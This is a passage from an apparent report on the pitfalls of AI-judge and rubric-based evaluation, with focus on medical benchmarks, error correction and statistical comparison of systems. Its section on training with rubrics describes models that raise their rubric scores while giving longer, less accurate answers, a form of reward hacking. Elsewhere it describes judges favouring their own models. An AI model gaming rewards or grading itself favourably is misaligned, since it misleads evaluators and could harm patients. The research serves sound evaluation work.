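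A strong model's mistakes may be harder to spot, so the researchers grouped the answers by how often all 12 judges misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups with enough data. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to about 1 in the hardest group, so difficulty explains part of its apparent bias.

No program can check the verdicts in HealthBench, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large models from different families as their reference. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, they found that GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points out of 100 higher than the reference did. Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher, and Llama 4 Maverick showed no self-preference. The reference may have undervalued GPT-5, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also rated it 1.9 points above the vote. Even so, a bonus of 2 or 3 points could decide a ranking, because o3 and GPT-5.1 were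 only 0.3 points apart in the HealthBench run described earlier. The bias was stronger on criteria that describe faults and on those about communication or emergency referrals.

Models can also favour other models in their own family, as the Gemma judges did with Gemma 3 4B. Abdoli and colleagues therefore did not let any judge mark answers from its own provider's models. This precaution matters even more when an AI judge picks the better of two answers, where Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference than in rubric scoring.

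### How judge errors distort a comparison

Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that labels answers as unsafe or acceptable. *Sensitivity* is the share of unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable answers that it labels acceptable. The observed unsafe rate combines the unsafe answers it catches with its false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

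A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. If system A gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and system B 4%, the judge would correctly flag 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% of A's answers and wrongly flag 0.98 × 0.05 = 4.9%, for an observed rate of 6.7%. Nearly three quarters of the answers it flags for A would be harmless. B's observed rate would be 8.4%. The judge would rank the two systems correctly, but B's observed rate would be only about a quarter higher than A's, although its true rate is twice as high.

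Now suppose that the judge raises more false alarms on A's answers, perhaps because A names the danger when it refuses a request and the judge reacts to the words. If specificity falls to 0.92 for A alone, the ranking reverses:

| System | True unsafe rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 6.7% |
| B | 4% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 8.4% |
| A, with more false alarms | 2% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 9.6% |

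A fall to 0.93 would have been enough. When unsafe answers are rare, almost every answer is a safe one that could be wrongly flagged, so a tiny difference in specificity can outweigh a large difference in safety. Testing more prompts makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

### More votes, more judges or no verdict

The cheapest remedy is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain came within three to five votes. Voting helps only where the judge is usually right, and makes the results worse where it is usually wrong. If the judge is right on 70% of runs, a majority of five is right 84% of the time, but if it is right on only 30%, the majority is right just 16% of the time.

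A panel of different models can correct errors that only one of them makes. This looks promising for agent work, because the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding logs. In Pombal and colleagues' test on IFEval, a five-model panel reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Voting cannot correct errors that the judges share. All three judges in Zhou and colleagues' study gave lower scores than the physicians, so their majority would also be too strict. Adding weaker judges can also make a panel less accurate. When Pan and colleagues' four judges disagreed on a criterion, the majority was right in 69.5% of cases, while o3 alone was right in 79.9%.

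When those four judges were unanimous, they were right 96.6% of the time. This suggests letting the panel decide only when all four agree and sending the other cases to people. Disagreement is probably a safer signal than a judge's stated confidence. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 judge models and found gaps between their confidence and their accuracy. Contentious cases are also difficult to identify in advance. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict physicians' disagreement from features such as length and wording, and did only slightly better than chance.

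Some evaluators drop disputed cases, which takes less work but changes what the score measures. The remaining cases are easier, and a system that gives many borderline answers has more of its cases dropped than one whose answers are clearly good or bad. Pombal and colleagues reduced self-preference by removing criteria on which judges disagreed. In a medical benchmark, though, this could remove many criteria about emergency referrals, on which physicians disagree in about a quarter of cases.

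### Correcting the score with human labels

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A's first result, this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.02, which is the correct value. The method comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to AI judges. People label a sample of answers that the judge has also marked, and their labels are compared with the judge's marks to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

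These estimates have to be accurate for the system under test. If evaluators correct A's observed 9.6% with the usual specificity of 0.95, they get 5.5%, which still places A behind B. With A's own specificity of 0.92, they get the right answer, 2%. Lee and colleagues show that their correction remains unbiased when the labelled sample differs from the test set, for example by containing a larger share of bad answers. This holds only if the judge makes each type of error at the same rate in both. Evaluators therefore need a labelled sample for each system, or at least a check that the judge's error rates do not differ between systems.

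The labelled sample is itself a source of noise, which the correction has to carry into the final result. Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the standard error (SE):

SE² ≈ [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed rate among *n* answers marked by the AI judge, *t* is the corrected rate, and *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity. People have labelled *m*₀ answers acceptable and *m*₁ unsafe. Suppose the judge marks 5,000 of A's answers and people label 200 answers acceptable and 200 unsafe. The corrected rate is 2%, with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 0 to about 5.6%, which is too wide to distinguish A from B. The standard error would still be 1.8 points if the judge marked five million answers, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from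 the estimate of specificity.

Lee and colleagues reduce this uncertainty by labelling a small pilot sample first and then collecting more of whichever type of answer contributes most to the error. In this example, almost all the labels should go to acceptable answers, which would lower the standard error to about 1.4 points. But if people ignored the AI judge and labelled 400 of A's answers at random, the standard error would be 0.7 points. They would also avoid searching through about 10,000 answers to find 200 unsafe ones, at a rate of 2%.

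*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often an AI judge reduces the number of human labels needed to reach the same precision. Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairs of judge and tested model on each of two benchmarks. The judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro, a text benchmark, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. Even these results make the judges look more useful than they are, because the calculation leaves out the work of finding enough right and wrong answers to label.

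An accurate judge did not always reduce the number of human labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right verdict on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 was right on 80.5% of the questions, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been almost as accurate. Using a judge saved the most labels when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. A release decision usually resembles the first case, since most answers are acceptable and the judge must find the few that are not.

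AI systems can still help people choose which answers to check. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by its stated confidence and drew a random sample from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimate of the model's accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 2.8 for a simple random sample. When they took equal numbers from every group, the error rose to 4.6 points because small groups used up too many labels. The method works even if the stated confidence is inaccurate, as long as the sampling within each group is random.

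For rubric totals, which are not simple yes/no results, evaluators can use *prediction-powered inference*. They take the AI judge's average over all answers and add the average difference between human and AI scores on the labelled sample. In Zhou and colleagues' 200 cases, the physicians gave scores averaging 7.4 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's. The method corrects for a constant bias, but inconsistent errors by the judge still make the estimate less certain. *PRECISE* (2026) applied the method to judgements of whether search results were relevant. It reports a slightly larger standard error with Claude 3 Haiku than with Claude 3 Sonnet, which separated relevant from irrelevant results more clearly. Lee and colleagues warn that such methods can become biased when the labelled sample is not typical of the test set.

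All these corrections assume the human labels are correct, so they move the score towards the labellers' standards. Abdoli and colleagues had only one person grade each answer. The systems scored much higher on Egyptian questions than on Iraqi ones, but the Iraqi and Egyptian graders also differed in leniency, so the researchers could not attribute the gap to the systems' knowledge alone. For a fair comparison of two systems, the same people should label both systems' answers without knowing which system wrote them. At least two people should label some of the same answers, to show where they disagree.

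## Which errors does a rubric miss?

A rubric score measures how well an answer meets the listed requirements, but not whether it also contains errors that nobody listed. A judge could therefore apply every criterion correctly and still give full marks to a dangerous answer. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a hundredfold overdose did not change the score, then tests how often medical rubrics miss such errors.

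### Criteria that check facts

The researchers began with MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each have a correct answer and a plausible false one. Many correct answers cited the findings of a particular study, but false answers rarely did. The researchers removed the pairs with such citations so that a judge could not use them as a clue, which left 490 of the 1,000 pairs.

The study compared three kinds of rubric. The first used the same 12 general criteria for every question, including one that the answer must be medically accurate. For the second, a model wrote about eight fairly broad criteria for each question. For the third, a model wrote about 29 per question, most of which named particular facts.

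To measure how well a rubric separated the two answers, the researchers used the *paired AUROC*, a version of a statistic called the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve:

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + half the share of ties

It is 1 if the correct answer always scores higher and 0.5 if the scores are no better than a coin toss.

With the general rubric, the result depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4.1 scored 0.794 and the small model Qwen3-14B scored 0.583. The choice of judge mattered much less with the 29 specific criteria, where they scored 0.826 and 0.785. Writing criteria for each question was not enough to improve the result, since GPT-4.1 did worse with the eight broad criteria (0.669) than with the general rubric.

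The researchers then removed the fact-checking criteria, which a judge could settle by looking something up, from the specific rubrics for the 195 hardest pairs. GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662, and ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. These criteria made up 79% of the total, so some of the extra ties may have arisen because the rubrics were much shorter. However, among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, fact-checking criteria were about twice as likely as the others to separate the answers. MedHallu was an easy test for specific rubrics, because the models that wrote them had seen most of the research abstract behind each correct answer.

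### One error in an otherwise unchanged answer

For their main experiment, Farrow and colleagues drew up a list of 13 types of medical error from published studies and revised it with clinicians. OpenAI's o3 answered questions from three benchmarks: 500 HealthBench conversations, HealthBench Professional, and LiveMedBench, which uses clinical cases from the internet. Two models decided which types of error could occur in each answer. Where they agreed, a third model inserted one error and left the rest of the answer almost unchanged. For a wrong dose, it could replace at most six tokens. A program checked the size of each edit, and another model checked that the error was present and could affect the patient's care.

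Twelve clinicians and medical students reviewed 117 of the altered HealthBench answers, with two reviewers for each. In 80.3% of reviews, they found that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. Reviewers agreed in 69.2% of cases. Both reviewers objected when the model replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin for a child's ear infection, because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children. Reviewers disagreed about an invented study that supported a correct figure on hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought the study would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to have the operation.

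The researchers then scored the original and altered answers separately, using each benchmark's own rubrics and recommended judge.

| Benchmark | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

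Ties were the most common outcome on all three. HealthBench Professional had the most ties, probably in part because its rubrics average about two criteria, compared with 11 in the HealthBench sample.

HealthBench's AUROC of 0.599 means that its rubrics caught about 20% of the errors, not 60%, if noise breaks ties equally often in each direction. The original answer scored higher in 31.1% of pairs, but some of those results were accidental. When GPT-4.1 marked the same answers again, 13% of the pairs had a different outcome. Under the same assumption about noise, about 11 of the 31 percentage points are due to chance. A better judge helps somewhat. On HealthBench answers altered by a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an AUROC of 0.656, compared with 0.608 for GPT-4.1.

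### Why a wrong dose escapes

The type of error mattered far more than the choice of judge. Three models decided which question-specific criteria concerned the altered part of each answer. The table shows the share of altered HealthBench answers that had no criterion concerning the altered part, alongside the clinicians' verdicts and the AUROC.

| Error | What the altered answer does | Reviews finding that care could change | No relevant criterion | Paired AUROC |
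|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 100% | 24% | 0.846 |
| Treatment error | Recommends treatment that contradicts the evidence | 94% | 45% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends treatment unsafe for this patient | 94% | 47% | 0.761 |
| Over-triage | Urges immediate care without need | 72% | 47% | 0.675 |
| Omission | Leaves out a critical step | 94% | 35% | 0.615 |
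| Wrong diagnosis | Names the wrong condition | 78% | 41% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralisation | Applies a finding to people it does not cover | 67% | 64% | 0.552 |
| Dosage error | Gives the wrong dose or schedule | 100% | 72% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | States an uncertain conclusion as certain | 67% | 79% | 0.541 |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds an unsupported diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 0.524 |
| Threshold error | Gives the wrong cut-off or target | 100% | 88% | 0.518 |
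| Evidence fabrication | Cites an invented study or statistic | 50% | 95% | 0.516 |
| Failure to seek information | Does not ask for necessary details | 56% | 33% | 0.335 |

*The last row rests on only six pairs for the AUROC and is too uncertain to interpret. The clinicians' figures rest on 18 reviews per type.*

All the reviewers agreed that the under-triage and dosage errors they saw could change a patient's care. The rubrics often caught under-triage but seldom caught dosage errors. A physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain knows that urgency matters and can include a criterion for it. To catch a wrong dose, the physician would have to foresee which drugs an answer might mention and state the right dose of each. Even the dosage criteria that the models classified as relevant worked less well than those for under-triage. One likely reason is that a criterion counted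 as relevant if it mentioned the drug, even if it didn't specify the dose.

The errors were injected, so these figures show how rubrics respond to errors, not how often AI systems make them. Real mistakes may affect several parts of an answer and be easier to notice. The averages also depend on the mix of errors. For example, 436 of HealthBench's 1,921 pairs involved invented evidence, the type of error that clinicians were least likely to think would change care. Nobody checked that o3's original answers were free of errors.

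The same kinds of error may lower one system's score more than another's. Original answers from OpenBioLLM-70B, an older medical model, scored higher than their altered versions in 46.7% of pairs, compared with 30.8% for o3. o3's answers were more than twice as long, which accounted for some of the difference. A comparison of the two systems could therefore understate the errors of the one that writes more.

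### Specific and general criteria

General criteria, such as a requirement that all medical claims be correct, might catch errors that the writers of specific criteria did not foresee. HealthBench already has 34 fairly general criteria that physicians wrote in advance for use in many conversations. For treatment errors, these separated the original answers from the altered ones about as well as the relevant specific criteria did, with single-criterion AUROCs of 0.667 and 0.677 respectively. For dosage errors, the general criteria were close to chance at 0.511, while the relevant specific ones reached 0.616.

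Judges also disagree more often about general criteria. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 87.6% of HealthBench's specific criteria but only 70.7% of the general ones. General criteria therefore extend a rubric's coverage but add noise. The noise should fall as judges improve, since GPT-4.1 did much better than Qwen3-14B with the general rubric in the MedHallu test.

Adding more criteria helped little. HealthBench conversations with two to six criteria had an AUROC of 0.573, and those with 16 or more had 0.597. Longer rubrics produced fewer ties but often favored the wrong response. Among pairs with different scores, the original scored higher 87.8% of the time with the shortest rubrics and 67.8% with the longest. Criteria unrelated to the error give the judge more chances to change a verdict at random.

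### Looking for errors directly

Farrow and colleagues tested two remedies. First, they turned their 13 error types into criteria worth −7 points each and had GPT-4.1 apply them to the HealthBench answers. These criteria caught 90.6% of the invented evidence, 86.4% of over-triage and 61.8% of treatment errors, but only 30.8% of wrong doses and 2.2% of omissions. Most of the criteria flagged fewer than 2% of the original answers, but the criterion for failing to ask for information flagged about 45%.

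The high figure for invented evidence is misleading. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, GPT-4.1 called 29 of them fabricated. It also called eight of ten real studies from before 2024 fabricated. The judge seems to have been reacting to unfamiliar studies, so this criterion could penalise a system for citing good recent evidence. The test also favoured the method, because the criteria named the same types of error that the researchers had injected.

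The second remedy was to check claims against outside evidence. GPT-4.1 split each answer into claims, searched the web for each one and checked whether the results supported it. The researchers tried this on 380 HealthBench pairs that the rubric had scored equally, excluding omissions because they contain no false claim to check. The system picked out the injected error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It worked well for wrong doses, flagging 93.8% of those it had picked out.

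However, the system also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of these claims may have been real mistakes by o3, and others may have been false alarms caused by poor search results. Either way, a clinician who followed up every flag would have to review more than half of the unaltered answers. At this level of accuracy, the method is better suited to choosing claims for a person to check than to deducting points automatically.

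### Training a model on the rubric

When developers use rubric scores as rewards in training, the model isn't penalized for errors that the rubric misses. The model can learn to raise its score without giving better answers, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Shan and Shao compare this to overfitting, because a rubric is only one of many reasonable lists of criteria for a question, and the model adapts to the peculiarities of that list.

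Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on machine-written rubrics for medical and scientific questions. They wanted to separate the effects of a poor judge from those of an incomplete rubric. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o mini as the training judge for medicine, the share all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

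Training with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not make up for what the rubrics left out. The three stronger models compared medical answers from before and after this training. They preferred the later answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

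The balance of the rubrics could plausibly explain the decline. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that rewarded including something, and only 8.6% to criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. After training, the model met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the avoidance criteria. The study does not prove that this imbalance caused the decline. The researchers trained only one model in each condition, and all the judges were AI models that may share a bias against long answers.

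*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead attributes much of the problem to adding up points, which lets a model make up for failing an important criterion by meeting many easy ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics. The model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the benchmark's more general physician-written criteria, which the researchers had not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both general criteria for the case, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in the text.

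The researchers tested this explanation by grouping related criteria and awarding a group's points only if the answer met every criterion in it. Without any change to the wording, this raised the score on the general criteria after training from 26.0 to 34.9. Making the answers 42% shorter under the old reward raised it only to 27.1. Even with grouping, the score was still far below the untrained model's 54.1, so the rubrics may also lack important criteria, as Mahmoud and colleagues propose.

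Training on rubrics can also improve models. In the same study, training with the ordinary summed reward raised a writing score from 49.2 to 64.6, and judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's writing. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with an answer key, accuracy rose from 41.1% to 44.7% for the smaller model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for the larger one. On medical exam questions, accuracy fell from 65.2% to 62.6% for the smaller model and hardly changed for the larger one.

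Better training methods may increase the benefit. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that its method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical test with an answer key, by 6.0 to 20.4 points over training with a fixed judge. The medical model in *ConRub-Med* (2026) was trained on criteria that combined several models' suggestions. It scored highest among the tested open-weight models on six of nine benchmarks. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes two ways to make rewards harder to exploit: randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, and repairing faulty rubrics before training.

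These results make a rubric score harder to interpret if a developer trained the system on similar rubrics. Under the more accurate judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model was still gaining on HealthBench when training ended, although judges without a rubric thought its answers had become worse overall. A buyer who saw only the HealthBench scores would have chosen the trained version. To detect this, evaluators can have judges compare the answers without a rubric and measure factual accuracy separately. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) records how many of the rubric's points an answer covers and, separately, whether it contains any unsupported or contradicted sentence.

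## When is a difference between two systems real?

In the HealthBench run described earlier, o3 finished 0.003 ahead of GPT-5.1 on 250 conversations. With another 250 conversations, or even a second set of answers to the same ones, GPT-5.1 could easily have come first. A difference is statistically real if this kind of chance variation would rarely produce one as large, but it may still be due to a biased judge.

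### Where the noise comes from

A score could have been different if the benchmark had contained other questions, if the model had given other answers, or if the judge had returned other verdicts. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls the noise from the choice of questions *data noise*. Questions vary in difficulty, so another equally good set would give a different mean. Wang calls the noise from the model's answers *prediction noise*. A language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so it answers the same question differently each time.

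Data noise matters only if the claim extends beyond the questions in the test. The US standards agency NIST distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. A hospital needs to know generalized accuracy, since its patients will ask questions that aren't in the test. Some developers run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the results as their margin of error. Wang objects that this leaves out data noise, because the questions never change.

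An AI judge's randomness is often a small part of the variability in a comparison. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) tested whether fine-tuning (further training on a narrow topic) had made two small models more self-interested or more willing to help with harmful requests. An AI judge labelled 600 of the answers twice and gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The judge's randomness accounted for 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and the tested models' randomness accounted for most of the rest.

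The choice of judge can account for a large part of the error in a benchmark score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models mark 141 answers to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. Adding more questions does not reduce the error from picking an unusually strict judge. In Messing's safety and political-ideology tests, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than one that allowed for choices such as which judge to use.

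A judge's strictness cancels out of a comparison only if the same judge scores both systems, so *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on medical models, compares only models scored by the same judge.

### Comparing two systems item by item

Suppose systems A and B answer the same 500 items. A averages 0.62 and B averages 0.59, and each system's item scores have a standard deviation of 0.30. If the two had answered separate sets of 500 items, the standard error of the difference between their means would be

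SE = √[(σ_A² + σ_B²) / N] = √[(0.09 + 0.09) / 500] = 0.019

The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 0.037. The difference of 0.03 is smaller than this margin, so the data would not be enough to show a real difference between the systems.

But A and B answered the same items, and an item that is hard for one system is usually hard for the other. A *paired comparison* uses this by subtracting B's score from A's on each item and treating the 500 differences as the data. Their variance depends on the correlation ρ between the two systems' scores:

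variance of the differences = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

With a correlation of 0.7 between the two systems' scores, the variance of their difference is 0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.054. The standard error falls to √(0.054 / 500) = 0.0104 and the margin to 0.020. The interval for A's lead now runs from 0.010 to 0.050, which excludes zero.

The separate intervals for A (0.594 to 0.646) and B (0.564 to 0.616) overlap considerably, but the paired test still finds a difference between the systems. Checking for overlap would give the wrong answer here because the separate intervals include the variation in difficulty that both systems share. Subtracting the paired scores removes that variation.

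Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the gain from pairing "free" because it needs no extra answers, but it requires scores on each item, which many leaderboards do not publish. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, made 40 pairwise comparisons of five open models across four benchmarks. An unpaired test would have needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one.

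### Collecting several answers to each question

Pairing removes much of the data noise, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. It doesn't reduce prediction noise, because the randomness in each model's answers is independent of the other's. Wang measured both kinds of noise in more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, after pairing, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from randomness in the answers.

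This makes repeated answers valuable. If each system answers every item *K* times and the evaluator averages the scores for each item, then

SE² = (data variance + prediction variance / *K*) / *N*

If two thirds of the variance of 0.054 in the example is prediction variance, collecting five answers per item reduces the total to 0.018 + 0.036 / 5 = 0.025, and the margin shrinks from 0.020 to 0.014. Even with unlimited answers, the margin would only fall to 0.012, because the data variance remains. If the judge marks each new answer separately, averaging also reduces the noise in its verdicts.

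Wang calculates the combined effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when each model solves about half. An unpaired test with one answer per problem can establish a difference only if it is at least about 11 percentage points. Pairing lowers this minimum to 8 points, and also averaging over several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, is not a good substitute for averaging repeated answers. On a set of programming questions, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it was data noise at 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8. Miller shows how this can happen with a model that, at a higher temperature, gets one true/false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it may always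 get the first right and the second wrong. The prediction noise within each question has then become data noise between questions, which averaging repeated answers cannot reduce.

All of Wang's data come from tasks with checkable answers, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may differ for rubric scores. Averaging can also reveal differences that are too small to matter. Wang gives the example of two models that answer each true/false question correctly 60% and 61% of the time. Enough repetitions would establish that the second is better, but both would get almost every question right if they gave the majority answer from many attempts.

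### When items are related

The formulas so far treat every item as independent evidence. Many benchmarks contain clusters of related items, such as several questions about one passage or one question in several wordings. If A beats B on one item in a cluster, it will probably beat B on the others, so they add less information than the same number of unrelated items. The *design effect* measures the loss:

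design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × correlation within clusters

Here *m* is the number of items in each cluster, and the correlation is between the A-minus-B differences on items in the same cluster. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. If the 500 items form 100 clusters of five with a correlation of 0.25, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2, and the items are as informative as 250 independent ones. The standard error rises by a factor of √2 to 0.0147, and the margin becomes 0.029, barely smaller than the lead of 0.03.

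When clusters differ in size, Miller's formula works directly from the data. If *d* is the difference on an item and *d̄* the average difference,

SE = (1 / *N*) × √[sum over clusters of (sum of *d* − *d̄* within the cluster)²]

DROP, a reading test, has about 16 questions per passage, and Miller found that accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error. Kaplan asked each question in six wordings and found that correlation among the wordings increased the variance of a comparison by a factor of up to three.

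Even a tiny correlation between questions in the same cluster matters if the clusters are large. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, whose 12,032 questions fall into 14 subjects. The fourth and fifth models were 6.6 points apart, and 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect that gap reliably. But the gap was concentrated in certain subjects. The correlation within subjects was only 0.036, yet with about 859 questions per subject the design effect was 31.5, which raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the benchmark contains. The correction is uncertain because there are only 14 subjects and other ways of grouping the questions gave different results.

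Rubrics also create clusters, because all the criteria for a given answer are applied to the same text. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison of research assistants, the 931 criteria belonged to 65 questions. Treating the verdicts as 931 independent items would make the result look far more precise than it is. The safe procedure is to compute one score per question, averaging across answers if there are several, before calculating the standard error.

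### Ten systems make 45 pairs

Even when two systems are identical, a 95% interval for the difference between them will exclude zero in about one comparison in 20. Kaplan checked this by comparing 40 versions of the models with themselves, using two independent sets of answers from each. On the self-interest questions, two of the 40 intervals excluded zero, which is the expected number.

False alarms become a problem when people make many comparisons and notice only the striking ones. Ten systems make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one pair would appear different at the 5% level. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. For 45 pairs, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the systems were equal)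 must be below 0.05 / 45 = 0.0011, so the difference must exceed 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96.

| Method | 95% margin for one planned comparison | Margin for any of 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 0.037 | 0.062 |
| Paired, independent items | 0.020 | 0.034 |
| Paired, clusters of five | 0.029 | 0.048 |

*The observed difference is 0.030.*

The example fails the correction even if its items are independent. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and is never stricter. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 45, the next with 0.05 / 44, and so on until one fails. The example's p-value is 0.041 with clustering, so it would pass only if all 44 other pairs had already passed.

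The right correction depends on how the evaluator chose the comparison. A hospital that shortlisted A and B before seeing any scores is making one comparison and needs no correction. A hospital that picked them from a table of ten systems because the gap looked interesting should correct for all 45 possible pairs.

### The top score and the ranks below it

The system at the top of a table is probably good, but luck has probably raised its score too. If ten systems like those in the example were equally good, the highest of their scores would exceed its true value by about 0.011 on average with independent items, and by about 0.016 with the clusters. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, and it affects any result selected because it is large. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found that harmful fine-tuning lowered the alignment of a model's answers on self-interest by about 18 points, one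 of the two clearest shifts among seven dimensions. On new questions, the drop was 12 points.

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much the top score was inflated on each of 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew a random subset of the tasks, ranked the models on it, and measured how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. They then scaled down the average excess to account for the full benchmark's larger number of tasks. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. The largest came from a benchmark with 50 tasks, and the smallest from WildBench, which has 988 tasks and an AI judge.

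On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the two leaders shared a score of 79.2% in February 2026. Picking the top scorer inflated that score by an estimated 0.9 points, so a better estimate was 78.3%. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. To check the method, the researchers split each benchmark's tasks in half, picked the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. These estimates don't include the variation that would come from running the systems again or regrading their answers. A buyer can avoid the inflation by choosing a system on one set of items and estimating its score on a fresh set.

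Ranks need intervals too. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, construct them from paired tests with Holm's correction:

best plausible rank = 1 + number of systems shown to be better

worst plausible rank = number of systems − number shown to be worse

If two of the other nine systems are significantly better than a given system and four are significantly worse, its rank is between 3 and 6. The evaluator must also say whether the 95% confidence applies to each system's interval separately or to all the intervals at once, which requires wider intervals.

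Whether a difference between two systems looks real depends on what counts as an independent unit. Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, using 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every combination of question and wording as a separate unit, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated each subject as a unit, which is appropriate for a claim about new subjects, the intervals overlapped and any of three models could have ranked fourth.

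Xu and colleagues group models whose rank intervals share at least one position. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading group contained 13 of 173 models. A table of such groups gives a buyer a fairer picture than a single winner does. Leaderboards that people check while new results are still arriving need even wider intervals, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) describes intervals that remain valid however often someone checks them.

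### How many items are enough?

Evaluators should decide the number of items before the test, starting from the smallest difference that would change the decision. The *power* of a test is the probability that it will detect a true difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, the required number of independent items is

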